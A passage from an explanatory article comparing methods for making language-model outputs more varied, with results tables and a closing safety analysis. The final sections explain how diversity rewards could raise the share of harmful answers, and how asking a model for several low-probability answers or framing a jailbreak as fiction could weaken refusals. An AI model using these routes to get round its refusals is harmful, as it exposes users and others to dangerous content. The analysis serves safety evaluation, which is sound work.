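The annotated models' average scores on nine reasoning and knowledge tests stayed within 1.4 points of the ordinary SFT models' scores. The annotated models' stories were much more varied at similar levels of judged quality.

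A further experiment supports the view that training on less varied examples makes a model's output less varied. Springer and colleagues trained models on sets of about 200,000 stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. The number of training topics had much less effect on the annotated models.

However, developers have to pretrain the model again. When the researchers added tags only during SFT, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, closer to the 6.64 of ordinary SFT than to the 7.67 of the full method. Their models were also very small by current standards. The largest was trained on 50 billion tokens, less than a hundredth as many as Olmo 3's base model.

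### Asking for several answers at once

Users of a finished model cannot retrain it, but they can change the sampling settings or the prompt. Raising the temperature does little to vary the plots that preference-trained models write, as the Olmo 3 stories showed. Springer and colleagues found that higher temperatures made their ordinary SFT model's stories worse and, past a certain point, stopped adding variety. They also asked finished Qwen and Llama models for up to 32 different stories in one conversation. This increased variety, but not to the level of the base models.

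*Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking a model for several answers, typically five, along with the probability that it would give each one. A stronger version asks only for answers with a probability below 10%. The reasoning is that a model trained to give the most typical answer will respond to "tell me a joke" with the most typical joke. If it is asked for a range of jokes with probabilities, the most typical response is a varied set, close to the range of jokes it saw in pretraining.

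In the paper's examples, three direct requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" each produced one in which a woman with the familiar name Elara vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories were about a friend's farewell email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song.

Verbalized Sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did, measured by embedding distance. In a test on poems with a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, direct requests after DPO kept 24% of the base model's diversity, while Verbalized Sampling kept 67%. Poem quality stayed about the same overall. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, but less in larger models, which also gained more variety.

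It is less clear how much the probabilities add to simply asking for a list. People rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list accounted for nearly all the gain. For stories, a list alone made almost no difference, although each average rests on only 30 pairs. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all possible answers. On simple questions with many answers, the plain request scored 92% for coverage with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 89% for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. With GPT-4o, the scores were 93% and 78%. That test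 did not include stories, where asking for probabilities seems to help most.

### Can a narrowed model still follow instructions to differ?

A user can also get variety by telling the model what view to take, if the model can still follow the instruction. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) finds that ordinary post-training can weaken this ability and proposes further training to improve it.

Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of everyday dilemmas and tested whether they could still take either side when told to. Each prompt stated a principle, such as putting personal choice first, and told the model to follow it even if it would otherwise recommend something else. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, their Llama 3.1 models could follow instructions for both sides on almost none of the test questions, so clever prompting would have done little to restore variety. The training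 was deliberately one-sided, so commercial models have probably lost much less of this ability.

The researchers restored the ability by briefly training these models to recognise which of two answers matched a described view. The models could then follow both sides on more than 90% of questions, while mostly keeping the side they had learned to favour by default. The recognition questions were worded similarly to the steering instructions, which may explain part of the recovery.

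Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to change the default. The developer chooses how often each view should appear, and training penalises departures from that mix. They prove that the ideal result changes only how common each view is, so if one argument for a view was twice as likely as another for the same view, it remains twice as likely. In a preliminary test in two settings, the method moved the mix closer to the target.

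### Which methods were tested for safety?

| Method | Gain in variety | Effect on quality | Test of refusals or jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability scaling | Found 44–90% of puzzle solutions, up from 10–32% | More high-scoring molecules; writing not tested | None reported |
| Annotated training | Avoided 56–85% of the loss in stories | Test averages within 1.4 points | None reported |
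| MoDA | Distance on open-ended questions rose from 0.13 to 0.48 | Mixed for varied answers; better accuracy without roles | None reported |
| Recognition training | Following both sides rose from near 0% to over 90% | Default views mostly unchanged | None reported |
| Verbalized Sampling | 1.6–2.1 times as varied in creative writing | Similar for poems; some loss in smaller models | Safety tested; no loss reported |

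Accuracy on mathematics or general knowledge cannot substitute for the results missing from the last column, because a model could keep all of its knowledge and still refuse fewer requests for the dangerous parts.

The training data for two of these methods did include safety examples. Springer and colleagues used the Tulu 3 SFT collection, in which about 100,000 of 939,000 prompts come from two safety datasets. About 8,000 of MoDA's training prompts came from the same collection, so roughly 850 probably came from those two datasets. *Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges that its method could produce more varied unsafe answers, and suggests adding safeguards for particular fields.

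### From harmless prompts to harmful ones

A model's stories can become more varied without weakening its refusals, because the model has a separate distribution of answers for each prompt. The refusals themselves can also vary, as they did in Akhondzadeh and colleagues' self-distilled models.

A method can weaken refusals if it rewards any kind of difference among answers to harmful prompts. Suppose a refusal earns a reward of 1 and a harmful answer earns 0.1. Ordinary reward training with a weak penalty would make the harmful answer extremely rare, but inverse probability scaling would give it a share of 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Ten different harmful answers with that reward would together make up half of the model's responses. A reward of exactly zero would avoid this, but reward models rarely give one. Sinha and colleagues warn that their method can preserve undesirable answers if the reward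 does not penalise them enough.

MoDA could create a similar incentive. If five roles refuse in nearly the same words and the sixth complies, the sixth answer differs most from the rest and would earn the largest bonus. The pass mark prevents this only if the reward model scores the harmful answer below that mark. That seems likely for a plain request for a weapon, but less certain for a jailbreak that makes the harmful answer look like good fiction.

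Annotated training could weaken refusals through the tags the model generates before it answers. The method preserves the model's pretrained habits of choosing what to write about, and refusals seldom follow questions in ordinary web text. Given a harmful prompt, the model might generate tags for a set of instructions and then write an answer to match. The safety examples might still teach it to refuse regardless of the tags. Testing the finished models on harmful prompts would show whether they do.

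Verbalized Sampling leaves the model unchanged, but attackers can also use it, since asking for five answers gives five chances of a harmful one. The version that asks for unlikely answers could raise the risk further, because the likely answer to a harmful prompt is a refusal. A strict test would include that version and count a set of five answers as unsafe if any of them is harmful.

Developers could limit these risks by encouraging variety only where they want it. Dierking and colleagues already do something similar, using a judge model to pick out the prompts where their target mix of views applies. A judge could likewise withhold the diversity bonus from harmful prompts. It would have the most trouble with jailbreaks disguised as fiction, since fiction is also where users most want variety.
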